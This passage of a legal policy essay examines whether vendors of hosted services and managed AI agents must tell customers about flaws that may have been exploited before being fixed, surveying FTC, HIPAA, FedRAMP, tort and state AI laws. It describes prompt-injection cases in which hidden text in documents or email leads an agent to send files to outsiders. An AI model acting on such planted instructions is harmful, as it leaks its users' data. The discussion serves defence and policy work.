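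The FTC later applied similar reasoning to Blackbaud, which sells fundraising and financial software to organisations such as charities. According to the FTC (2024), a hacker removed data belonging to Blackbaud's customers in 2020, and the company waited nearly two months to tell them. The Record reports that the company's notice told customers "No action is required on your end" because the hacker had not reached personal information about the people in their records. Blackbaud learned two weeks later that this was wrong but did not correct it until October. The FTC called the notice deceptive. It also alleged that the inaccurate notice and the months-long delay in correcting it were together unfair, as Perkins Coie explains.

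The most recent case, against Illuminate Education, is narrower. The company stored student records for schools in cloud databases, and a hacker gained access to the data of 10.1 million students. The FTC alleged that Illuminate waited nearly two years to tell some school districts, although it had promised timely notice. According to Mondaq, the complaint treated the late notice as deceptive because it broke that promise, and did not separately claim that the delay was unfair. The order imposed no fine, but it forbids Illuminate to misrepresent how quickly it will report breaches. The commissioners approved it 2–0, according to the FTC, and MLex's *US FTC gives final nod to settlement with Illuminate over student data* (2026) dates the final approval to 5 June 2026.

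The FTC has left the 2022 post on its website, and the Illuminate order shows that it still acts against vendors that notify business customers late. But the order does not show whether the current commissioners would accuse a vendor that had promised nothing. If they would not, a vendor could lower its risk by making weaker promises in its contracts. Both Blackbaud and Illuminate settled, so no court ruled on the theory in either case.

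In both cases an attacker had certainly taken data, and the 2022 post also concerns a "breached entity". A vendor that knows only of possible exploitation could therefore argue that the position does not apply to its silence. It has less protection if it says something misleading. If the mail agent's vendor announces that it has "no evidence of exploitation" and that customers need do nothing, readers may reasonably assume that it searched the whole five months. The FTC could call the announcement deceptive, much as the court in the Google+ case found that a technically accurate report might mislead investors. The vendor could avoid this problem by adding that its logs began on 4 May.

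### HIPAA: what the presumption of breach presumes

HIPAA, the federal health data law, requires less proof once someone has obtained patient data without permission. It applies to organisations such as hospitals and health insurers ("covered entities") and to vendors that handle patient data for them ("business associates"). Section 164.402, in eCFR's *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), treats an impermissible acquisition, access, use or disclosure of patient data as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that the data were compromised.

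This presumption of breach applies only after someone has acquired, opened, used or disclosed the data in a way HIPAA does not permit. A flaw that would have allowed this is not enough. *Breach Notification Rule*, a summary from the health department (HHS), also ties the presumption to an impermissible use or disclosure. The burden-of-proof rule has the same condition. It requires the organisation to show either that it sent every required notice or that no breach took place.

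Suppose one of the mail agent's 1,000 customers is a clinic. The vendor's logs begin on 4 May and show no suspicious forwarding. Nobody has established that a stranger received patient data between January and April, so the presumption does not apply to those months. The breach rule therefore does not require the vendor to warn the clinic about them.

Now suppose the logs show that on 20 May the agent forwarded a list of 300 patients and their diagnoses to an unknown address. HIPAA does not permit that disclosure, so the vendor must treat it as a breach unless a risk assessment shows that compromise is unlikely. The assessment has to consider at least these four factors:

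- what the data contained, and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who used or received the data
- whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk

The list names the patients, a stranger received it, and the vendor cannot get it back or tell whether the stranger opened the message. The vendor would therefore have to notify the clinic. If the agent had mistakenly sent the same list to another hospital, and the hospital had deleted the message unopened, the assessment could reasonably support not notifying the clinic.

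Poor records therefore protect the vendor as long as nobody can show that a stranger received patient data. Once someone can, the same records make it harder for the vendor to prove that compromise was unlikely. For example, a vendor with good logs might be able to show that a message bounced, while a vendor without them would have to notify the clinic.

The rule is less clear when an attack is only partly proved, because section 164.402 does not specify how much evidence of unauthorised access is needed for the presumption to apply. If Google had found altered software in the runtime of a hospital's Dialogflow chatbot, but no record of which conversations the software had read, it would be hard to deny that the attacker had seen patient data, so the presumption should apply.

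A software error that shows data to another customer can also trigger the presumption. HIPAA makes an exception when the organisation believes in good faith that the recipient could not reasonably have kept the information. The exception might cover a page that appeared only briefly, but it would rarely cover a bug like Asana's, because AI assistants often store their conversations.

Section 164.410 requires a vendor that is a business associate to notify the covered entity without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. The vendor must also identify, as far as possible, each person whose data were involved. A breach counts as discovered once the vendor would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence", so a vendor cannot delay the deadline by refusing to read its logs. The diligence standard does not help if the vendor has already deleted the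 logs, because later diligence cannot recover them.

A customer's logs may also expire before the sixty days are up. If the vendor discovered the breach on 3 June, the outer limit would be 2 August. By then, a clinic that kept its audit log for 30 days could look back only to 3 July, a month after the flaw was fixed. Waiting that long might count as unreasonable delay, but the clinic would still have lost the log entries from before the fix.

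### FedRAMP: from suspected incidents to likely ones

FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, used to have a rule that came close to covering possible exploitation. Its *Incident Communication* required providers to report any incident, "suspected or confirmed", that resulted in the actual or potential loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. They had to report it within one hour of their security team identifying it. They also had to tell customers they suspected were affected, as well as those they knew were.

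If the mail agent's customers had included federal agencies, this rule would probably have required its vendor to warn them. Strangers could have read the agencies' mail for five months, which looks like a potential loss of confidentiality. The federal definition of an incident also includes an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" information. An open route into a mailbox arguably does that even without any sign of an attack, though the vendor might have argued otherwise.

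FedRAMP has now abandoned the broad test. In its proposal for the change, *RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures*, FedRAMP admitted that providers had not consistently followed the old procedures and that it had not consistently enforced them. It attributed this to the procedures' breadth and lack of clarity, and noted that most certified providers rarely reported any incident. This is useful evidence against a rule that depends on suspicion alone, but it is not conclusive, because a clearer rule that was consistently enforced might have worked better.

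FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) requires providers to report an incident that affects, or is "likely" to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. FedRAMP (2026) defines "likely" as a reasonable degree of probability in the context. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) concludes that providers no longer have to report a merely potential loss. Providers have been able to adopt the rules since 4 July 2026, and those already certified must follow them from 1 January 2027, subject to grace periods.

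The deadlines depend on the service's certification class and the expected harm. In Class D, for the most sensitive uses, the provider has between 15 minutes and one hour to send its first report. In Class C it has between one hour and one business day, and in Class B between six hours and one business day. The time runs only from when the provider decides that the incident is reportable, but it must decide promptly. If it does not then estimate the harm, it must meet the deadline for the worst rating. As with HIPAA's presumption, uncertainty counts against the provider only once an incident meets the first test.

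A 4% chance that an attacker reached a particular agency's mail does not seem to make an effect on that agency likely. But the definition covers federal customer data in general, not the data of one agency. If the vendor had 30 agency customers, each with an independent 4% chance, the probability that an attacker had reached at least one would be

1 − 0.96³⁰ ≈ 71%

The chances would not actually be independent, because one attacker might hit many agencies or none, so the true figure would probably be lower. Still, a vendor with many agency customers may have a reportable incident without knowing which agencies were affected. The rules require the vendor to tell FedRAMP and the agencies that are directly affected or likely to be, but do not address an agency whose individual risk is small.

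### Monthly reports on fixed flaws

FedRAMP's vulnerability rules may help these agencies more than its incident rules do. The vulnerability rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, with a grace period ending in March 2027. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to report all their work on detected vulnerabilities to FedRAMP and every agency that uses the service, at least once a month. For each flaw, the report normally includes when and how the provider found it, how much harm it could have done and how the provider resolved it.

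A provider that silently fixed a detected flaw would break this rule even if nobody had exploited it. The provider may leave out details that would help attackers, but it must tell agencies enough to judge the risk. Unlike the CVE rules, this duty does not depend on whether the provider thinks the flaw deserves a public record.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) also requires providers to "assess exploitation of" every flaw they detect. The phrase most naturally means that they must find out whether someone used the flaw. On that reading, the requirement goes further than any of the state or European rules, because it makes the search compulsory. But it does not expressly require the monthly report to include the result of that search, the start of the exposure window or the period the logs covered. Providers must add other information only if they decide it would help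 agencies assess or reduce the risk.

Agencies may also overlook the entry. FedRAMP recommends that they normally review only flaws that are overdue or that the provider has decided not to fix fully, and only above a certain level of harm. One exception is a flaw for which the provider recommends action. The mail agent's vendor fixed its flaw the same evening, so an agency following this advice might never read about it unless the vendor asked the agency to search its mail. CVE records marked as needing no action may be overlooked in the same way.

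FedRAMP also recommends that providers in Classes C and D treat certain serious flaws as reportable incidents while they remain open. A flaw qualifies if it is likely exploitable, attackers can trigger it from the internet, and it could cause severe harm to one agency or substantial harm to several. FedRAMP's definition covers systems that only receive harmful material from the internet, so a prompt injection sent by email should qualify. The recommendation stops applying once the provider has reduced the possible harm. It is therefore useful when a repair is slow, as with the seven months Google took on Rogue Agent, but does little for customers who need to know about the months a flaw was open before a quick repair.

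These duties protect only federal agencies. A private company that uses the same service has no right to the monthly report. It could ask for a copy in its contract, and the vendor would already have written most of the report.

### The duty to warn after a sale

Product liability law can require a warning when a seller knows of a danger, even if no one has been hurt yet. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, summarises court-made law in works called Restatements. Under Section 10 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after a sale if a reasonable seller would have warned.

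A reasonable seller would give a warning when four conditions hold. First, the seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm to people or property. Second, it can identify the people to warn, and they are probably unaware of the danger. Third, it can reach them with a warning they can act on. Fourth, the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

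Apart from the first condition, the test fits the mail agent well. The vendor can identify all 1,000 customers, who have no other way to learn of the flaw and could act on a warning. Emailing them costs very little compared with the possible loss.

The rule is much harder to apply to hosted software. The same Restatement defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed for use or consumption, and it excludes services. A customer of the mail agent pays for access to software that stays on the vendor's machines and doesn't buy a copy. A court could treat the agent as a product by analogy, since it comes in a standard form and can fail in the same way for everyone, but the court could as easily call it a service.

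The first condition raises the same timing question as the NIS2 rule on cyber threats. After the repair, the agent no longer poses the old risk, but a password stolen before then remains dangerous until the customer changes it.

Purely financial losses are also harder to recover, because the rule concerns harm to people or property and American courts usually leave such losses to contract law. A company that loses a bid because a competitor saw its price list has lost money, but its property is intact. It would have to persuade the court that the stolen data were property, or rely on its contract, which the vendor probably wrote.

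The customer would also have to prove that the missing warning caused its loss. It would first have to show that an attack took place, which the records cannot establish when exploitation is only a possibility. Section 10 may therefore give a vendor a reason to warn customers in advance, but it offers little to a customer who only suspects that it was a victim. Section 10 is also part of a Restatement, not a statute, so it is binding only in states whose courts have adopted it, and some have not.

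### AI safety laws that send reports to the state

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under SB 53, developers normally have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act allows 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to send the report to their business customers.

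SB 53 also covers a different kind of incident, such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The theft of a company's invoices through a mail agent would normally fall far below that threshold.

Many agent vendors are outside these laws because they build on another company's model. If the mail agent's vendor rents its model, it has no duty to report under either law. If a large developer reports an incident to California, a business customer cannot get the report through a public records request, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law.

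## Should managed agents have their own notification rule?

No European or American law gives every customer of a hosted service the right to hear that someone may have exploited a flaw before the vendor fixed it. Vendors have mostly decided for themselves what to say, with very different results:

| Incident | What customers could see | What the vendor said, and to whom | Evidence the vendor had |
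|---|---|---|---|
| Google+, 2018 | Nothing about which apps had read their hidden details | Nothing for seven months, then a public post | Two weeks of logs from about three years |
| Twitter, 2022 | Nothing | Nothing until the data was for sale, then direct notice to confirmed victims and a public notice | An unspecified search, later a sample of the stolen data |
| Copilot audit log, 2025 | A log with files missing | Nothing to customers | None published |
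| Asana, 2025 | Old conversations with their AI assistants, if they had kept them | Direct notice to every customer that had used the feature | Records of who had used it |
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Queries and logins in their connected systems | A public alert and direct notices, which at first left out some customers at risk | Confirmed theft from Salesforce, little about other connections |
| Entra ID, 2025 | Changes to their data, but not reading | A public CVE record that asked for no action | Internal telemetry from an unstated period |
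| Rogue Agent, 2026 | Playbook edits, if they had switched on the log | A press statement that asked for no action (direct notice unknown) | Not stated |

Vendors with the poorest evidence of whether a flaw had been exploited often told customers the least, as with Google+ and the Copilot audit log. A notification rule could require a vendor to disclose more when its records are less able to rule out exploitation.

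### One flaw under the existing rules

Suppose a managed agent platform has 1,000 business customers, whose agents can open email, shared documents and a sales database. For 210 days, a stranger could hide text in a document and so make an agent send other files to an outside address. The vendor then fixed the flaw. Its runtime logs cover the last 30 of those days and show no attack. The flaw and all the probabilities and dollar amounts below are invented.

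| Rule | Must the vendor tell its customers? |
|---|---|
| CVE Program rules | No. They recommend a public record but do not require one. |
| GDPR | Probably not, because the vendor is not reasonably certain that anyone reached personal data. |
| NIS2 | Probably not, unless customers still face a threat, such as a stolen access token. |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Not for an ordinary cloud service. For a covered product, not without reliable evidence of an attack, though from December 2027 the vendor would have to publish details of the fixed flaw. |
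| US state breach laws | Probably not, because a small chance of an attack is not a reasonable belief that one happened. |
| FTC Act | No clear duty, but anything the vendor says must not mislead. |
| HIPAA | No, because nobody has established that a stranger received patient data. |
| FedRAMP | Yes, but only federal agencies, in a monthly report. |
| Standard contracts of Google, Microsoft and AWS | No. They promise notice only of an actual breach of the vendor's security. |

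The vendor could stay silent towards almost all its customers without clearly breaking any of these rules.

### When a warning is worth its cost

Before opening the logs, the vendor thinks that each customer has a 5% chance of having been attacked. If an attack was equally likely on any day and the logs would have shown it, log coverage is 30/210, or one seventh. The formula for a clean search then gives

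(0.05 × 6/7) / (1 − 0.05 × 1/7) ≈ 4.3%

A customer that receives a notice can review its records. Suppose a review costs $5,000 and, if there had been an attack, would save $200,000 because the customer could replace stolen passwords before the thief used them. The review is worth doing if the chance of an attack is above 5,000/200,000, or 2.5%. If the chance is 4.3%, a thousand reviews would cost $5 million and save about $8.6 million on average.

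Other inputs give other answers:

| Change to the example | Chance of an attack after a clean search | Review pays above | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 2.5% | Yes |
| The vendor starts from 2%, not 5% | 1.7% | 2.5% | No |
| The vendor has 180 days of logs | 0.7% | 2.5% | No |
| The review would find only half of attacks | 4.3% | 5% | No |
| An indicator cuts the cost of a review to $500 | 4.3% | 0.25% | Yes |
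| An indicator and 180 days of logs | 0.7% | 0.25% | Yes |

The indicator makes the biggest difference. If the vendor supplies a distinctive phrase from the hidden text, an employee can search the company's documents for it in an hour or two, which is worthwhile even if an attack is quite unlikely. Without that phrase, someone has to read seven months of agent activity. Timing matters too, as the row in which a review finds only half of attacks shows. Customers may spend $5,000 on a review that cannot find anything if the vendor waits until their logs have expired to notify them.

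These averages also hide large differences between customers. A clinic whose agent reads medical letters could lose far more than $200,000, while a company whose agent handles only public brochures can ignore the notice. The vendor usually cannot tell how much each customer could lose, so it may be right to send the notice even when the average customer should not pay for a full review.

A vendor could fairly object that 4.3% is too high. The figure is about right if the main worry is a single attacker who would have used the flaw on many customers within a few days. But if different attackers struck different customers throughout the 210 days, a 5% rate would mean about 50 victims, seven of them in the last 30 days. Finding none in the logs would then suggest that 5% was much too high. If attackers hit more than three customers a month on average, the chance of a month with no attacks would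 be below 5%. The vendor could therefore reasonably estimate that the six months without logs held no more than about 18 victims, or 1.8% of its customers. This would justify a calmer notice, but it is a poor reason for silence, because an indicator would still make the search worthwhile at 1.8%, and the estimate assumes that the logs would have revealed an attack.

### Why agents might need a rule of their own

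The Rogue Agent case showed that customers cannot inspect the runtime their agents run in. Matthew Radolec of Varonis told Axios that companies were adopting AI tools faster than technology firms could fully secure them. If so, a growing number of customers rely on runtimes they cannot inspect.

An agent also acts with permissions its owner has given it, so when hidden text makes it open a contract, the log shows the customer's own agent opening a file it was allowed to open. The log can also be incomplete. Datadog Security Labs reports that Microsoft logs Copilot interactions only for signed-in users. If someone had used the Copilot Studio logging gap to open an agent to anonymous users, the audit log would have included neither that change nor those users' conversations with the agent.

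A customer investigating an agent may have to check everything it connects to, as Drift's customers did. For the invented flaw, that would mean checking the customer's email, documents and sales database, which probably keep different logs for different periods. The vendor may be the only one who knows which of these an attacker could reach through the flaw.

The strongest argument is that the hidden text may still be in a customer's document folder long after the vendor has deleted its logs. The customer needs an indicator to find it, so if the vendor fixes the flaw without telling customers, the best remaining evidence goes unused.

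A rule for agents could deal with these problems directly by requiring the vendor to supply a search phrase, list the tools the flaw could reach and give each customer a record of what its agent did. A general breach law is unlikely to be this detailed.

### The same problem without an agent

The Entra ID flaw involved no AI, yet it also let an attacker read data without leaving a trace and pose as a legitimate user. The attacker could have moved from Entra ID into Microsoft 365 and Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, and from one company to another. When one organisation invites another's employee as a guest, its directory stores an identifier that an attacker could have used to impersonate that employee in their own organisation. Mollema concluded that a single token would have been enough to gather, within minutes, the information needed to break into most of the world's tenants, but tested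 the individual steps only on test tenants. Still, a rule limited to agents would not have covered this flaw, which put far more organisations at risk than Rogue Agent did.

An attack on Microsoft in 2023 caused real harm in a similar way. A group affiliated with China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of US officials and private experts, reports that the State Department discovered the attack because it had paid for more detailed logs, which few, if any, other victims had. Microsoft later switched these logs on for the others but could not supply earlier ones because it had never collected them. It first told the Commerce Department that the attackers had got in on 21 June, but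 other logs later showed that they had been there since 6 June.

Deciding which products count as agents would also be hard. ServiceNow had one flaw in its AI agent components and another that let strangers query customers' tables. An agent rule would probably cover only the first, although a customer might have lost the same data through either. Drift was an AI chatbot, but the thieves used its access tokens and did not need to mislead a language model. An agent rule would also give vendors a reason to describe their products as something else.

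What customers can see is therefore a better test than whether the product uses AI. A rule based on it might read:

> A vendor that fixes a serious flaw in a hosted service must notify every customer whose data the flaw could have exposed, unless reliable records show that nobody used it against that customer.

This rule would cover both the Entra ID flaw and the hypothetical one. It would exempt a vendor that had searched complete records, as AWS did in the AppSync case.

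The rule should count only the vendor's own records and those that customers receive by default. If it also counted logs that customers could have bought, a vendor could avoid sending notices by selling a log that few customers buy. Microsoft, for example, charges customers by use for audit logs of non-Microsoft AI applications.

One part of the case for a separate agent rule is sound. When an attacker may have left instructions in the customer's own documents or email, the vendor should have to supply an indicator of compromise if it can. A general rule about hosted services could include this requirement in a single clause.

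### Whether customers would read the notices

A broad rule could produce too many notices for customers to review properly. Suppose a company uses 40 hosted services, and each vendor reports six serious flaws a year. The company would receive 240 notices, about one every working day. If each review cost $5,000, the company would spend $1.2 million a year on them. Its staff would probably start to ignore the notices, including any about a real attack.

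The 2023 attack on Microsoft's email service provides some evidence that people ignore warnings. Microsoft contacted victims by text message, by email to their recovery accounts and through pop-ups in an app. Some told the FBI that they had ignored the messages as spam. The FBI then decided to notify every account owner it had identified. Don Bacon, a member of Congress, received an email from Microsoft that looked like a possible fraud, so he changed his password without using its link. He learned only a month later, from the FBI, that someone had broken into his account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also worried that some of the 63 prominent people Microsoft had notified might not pay attention.

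These people were targets of a real attack, so customers might be even more likely to ignore a notice that reports only a possibility. But the Cyber Safety Review Board did not measure how many people ignored the messages, and its examples mostly involve people who thought the warnings were fake, not people who complained of receiving too many. Many recipients were also private individuals, whereas a vendor of business software can usually reach an administrator whose job includes dealing with such messages.

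The Board drew the same lesson. It proposed an easily recognisable alert on victims' phones, modelled on the "amber alerts" that American authorities send about abducted children, and asked providers to check that victims of the most serious attacks had received their notices. It did not recommend fewer notices. For the invented flaw, the vendor could put the warning in the console where administrators already manage their agents, see who had opened it, and telephone those who had not.

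To limit the number of notices, a rule could cover only flaws that might have exposed customers' data and let vendors combine less urgent notices. These limits may soon matter more, because vendors will have more to announce if AI models help them find and fix many more flaws.

### Whether notices would help attackers or discourage vendors

A message to 1,000 companies will probably leak. If it explains how the attack worked, someone may find a variant that the fix does not stop. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in Copilot, Varonis found SearchLeak, another way to steal data from the same product. This shows that related flaws can remain after a fix, but not that anyone learned the later technique from the earlier disclosure.

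The vendor can reduce this danger by looking for variants of the flaw before it publishes any details. In the Entra ID case, Mollema credited Microsoft's staff with searching other services for similar flaws. Customers can start investigating without those details if they know the dates, the kinds of data at risk and a trace to search for. Where even a trace would help attackers, the vendor could at least ask customers to save their logs and give them the rest of the information later.

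A duty to notify could also discourage vendors from looking for flaws. If every discovery meant writing to 1,000 companies, a manager might decide to test less. But SearchSecurity's 2021 article *Why cloud bugs don't get CVEs, and why it's an issue* described how cloud providers could put off fixing flaws without public disclosure.

Outsiders found the flaw or the attack in most of the incidents above, so a vendor would not have avoided those reports by stopping its own testing. But there are some flaws that only the vendor can find. A rule could therefore treat a vendor more leniently if it found the flaw itself and reported it promptly, and could state that a notice of possible exploitation is not an admission of a breach. The vendor's reputation would still suffer, and Google's lawyers worried about more than legal liability when they discussed the Google+ bug.

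### A presumption of breach when logs are inadequate

HIPAA already presumes a breach once someone unauthorized has received patient data. A stricter law could presume one earlier, whenever a vendor cannot show from its logs that nobody exploited a serious flaw.

For the invented flaw, this would go too far. The logs cover only a seventh of the exposure window, so all 1,000 customers would have to treat the flaw as a breach. Many would report it to regulators, and some would write to the people whose data their agents had handled. Yet for each customer, the chance that no attacker had reached its data would be more than 95%.

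A narrower presumption would only require the vendor to tell its customers, who could then investigate before deciding whether to tell anyone else. Larsen and colleagues gave Drift's customers similar advice, but they had much stronger grounds because they knew attackers had stolen data from many of those customers.

The narrow version would reward vendors for keeping good records. With 180 days of logs, the vendor in the example could reduce the estimated chance that an attack had occurred to 0.7%, and a law might excuse it from notice at that level. But the law would have to account for what the logs could reveal as well as how many days they covered. Copilot's audit log existed throughout the period in which it left out files, so it would have passed a test that counted only days. A regulator would need technical experts to judge what the logs could reveal, and vendors would dispute the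 result.

FedRAMP's vague duty to report "potential" losses failed, which suggests that a rule for managed agents should rest on facts that are easier to check: whether the vendor fixed a serious flaw, when the flaw began, and how far back the vendor's logs go.

### Direct notice with indicators

A law could also require the vendor to notify customers directly, without presuming anything. The vendor would give each customer the exposure window, the dates its logs cover and, where possible, an indicator. In the example, the indicator alone would cut the cost of a thousand reviews from $5 million to $500,000.

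The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended something close to this in 2024. It said cloud providers should tell customers what they do and do not know when they start to investigate an incident, and should correct significant errors promptly. Microsoft had published an explanation in September 2023 of how the attackers probably got its key, and soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of it. It corrected the explanation only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had considered the errors "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers had relied on the explanation to judge whether Microsoft's systems were safe.

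Both recommendations would have improved Salesloft's early notices. But the Board wrote about "a cyber incident", and a vendor could argue that this term doesn't cover a fixed flaw with no sign of an attack, so a law would have to mention such flaws explicitly.

Some attacks leave no trace for customers to find, and in those cases the vendor should say so in the notice. An Entra ID customer could not have found out whether someone had copied the recovery keys for its encrypted computers, but it could have replaced the keys.

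### Minimum logging

The Board proposed that cloud providers log every access to a customer's business data. Providers would have to make the log available for free and keep it for at least six months by default. The proposal includes access by the provider itself, so it would probably cover an agent runtime that opens a customer's files.

For the invented flaw, customers would have records for about 180 of the 210 days. Dialogflow's data-write log, which is off by default, falls well short of the proposed standard, while Copilot's audit log roughly meets the time limit.

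The Board wanted much longer retention for the most sensitive systems. Microsoft could not determine how or when the attackers had stolen its key because it no longer had the logs. The Board therefore recommended that providers keep records of access to such keys for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires. It suggested keeping some valuable types of log for ten years or more.

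Keeping logs longer can harm employees' privacy, since a record of everything an agent has opened can reveal a good deal about an employee. The law could limit the harm by requiring log entries to name the files and times but omit the text of conversations, and by restricting access to the logs.

A log can omit events that the vendor promised to record, as the gaps in Copilot Studio showed. Datadog Security Labs had also reported a fifth type of missing entry there, but Microsoft said this was working as intended and changed its documentation. A minimum standard would therefore need regular tests, preferably by someone other than the vendor.

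Better logs would not replace notices either, because most customers would need a warning before they knew what to look for. The State Department caught the 2023 attack because its staff had spent three years learning what unusual access to a mailbox looked like and had built their own alert. The Board heard that few organisations studied the mailbox access log in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

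### A public record for every serious flaw

The Board also recommended that cloud providers publish CVE records for all their flaws, including those that require no action from customers. *Increasing transparency in cloud security*, a post by the cloud security company Wiz, notes that the CVE Program's new rules and Microsoft's promise to publish records both came soon after the Board's report. The report may have influenced Microsoft, but the promise covers only critical flaws.

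Nir Ohfeld of Wiz told SearchSecurity in 2021 that users sometimes do have to act, and that they have no way to discuss a flaw that has no name. His first point counters the usual objection that customers have nothing to install.

ChaosDB, a flaw that Wiz found in Microsoft's Cosmos DB database service in 2021, supports Ohfeld's view. It exposed the keys to customers' databases, which customers had to replace themselves. According to Wiz, it was also unclear how long the keys had been exposed, so customers had trouble judging their risk. A CVE record would have identified the flaw, but customers also needed to know when their keys had been exposed.

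For the invented flaw, a public record would take the vendor little effort and could reach former customers whose addresses it no longer has, but many small companies would never see it. It would work best if it included the exposure window and the indicator and was published alongside direct notice.

A record for every flaw may be too much. Even Korman, who strongly criticised Microsoft's silence about the Copilot log, wrote in Pistachio's post that it might be acceptable to say nothing about "some esoteric exploit". A duty limited to flaws that could have exposed customers' data or damaged their records would exclude most trivial flaws. It would still have covered the Copilot log flaw, which fell below Microsoft's severity threshold.

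### Contracts and voluntary codes

The UK government's *Software Security Code of Practice*, updated in January 2026, sets out 14 principles for companies that sell software, including hosted software, to businesses. The code is voluntary, but customers can refer to it in negotiations or write its principles into their contracts without waiting for a new law.

One of the code's principles is that vendors should report flaws "to relevant parties where appropriate". These parties can include customers, regulators and public databases of flaws. The vendor assesses the risk, then decides whom to tell and when. The law firm Slaughter and May says the code recommends that vendors promptly notify customers of the flaws they identify. That reading is generous, because "where appropriate" would let the vendor in the invented example decide that no report was needed.

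Another principle is that vendors should inform customers about notable incidents that may affect them significantly. The code defines an incident as unauthorised access or attempted access, so a failed attack can count. This definition is broader than those in most breach laws, but it still doesn't cover a flaw with no sign of attempted access.

The government is developing a certification scheme based on the code. It could make the principle on reporting flaws more useful by requiring vendors to write down why they did not tell customers about a serious flaw and show an assessor those reasons.

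A contract can be more precise. A customer could require notice of possible exploitation, six months of free audit records, and an indicator where one exists. eWeek advised customers to check whether someone logs changes to their agents and whether several agents share the same infrastructure. Both questions are easier to settle before signing.

The weakness of contracts is that few customers can negotiate them. If 50 large companies among the 1,000 obtained such a clause, the vendor would have to warn those 50 about the hypothetical flaw but could leave out the other 950. It might still warn everyone, because the news would probably spread and it would already have written the message. But the smaller companies would be relying on the vendor's goodwill, and they often lack the staff to discover an attack themselves.
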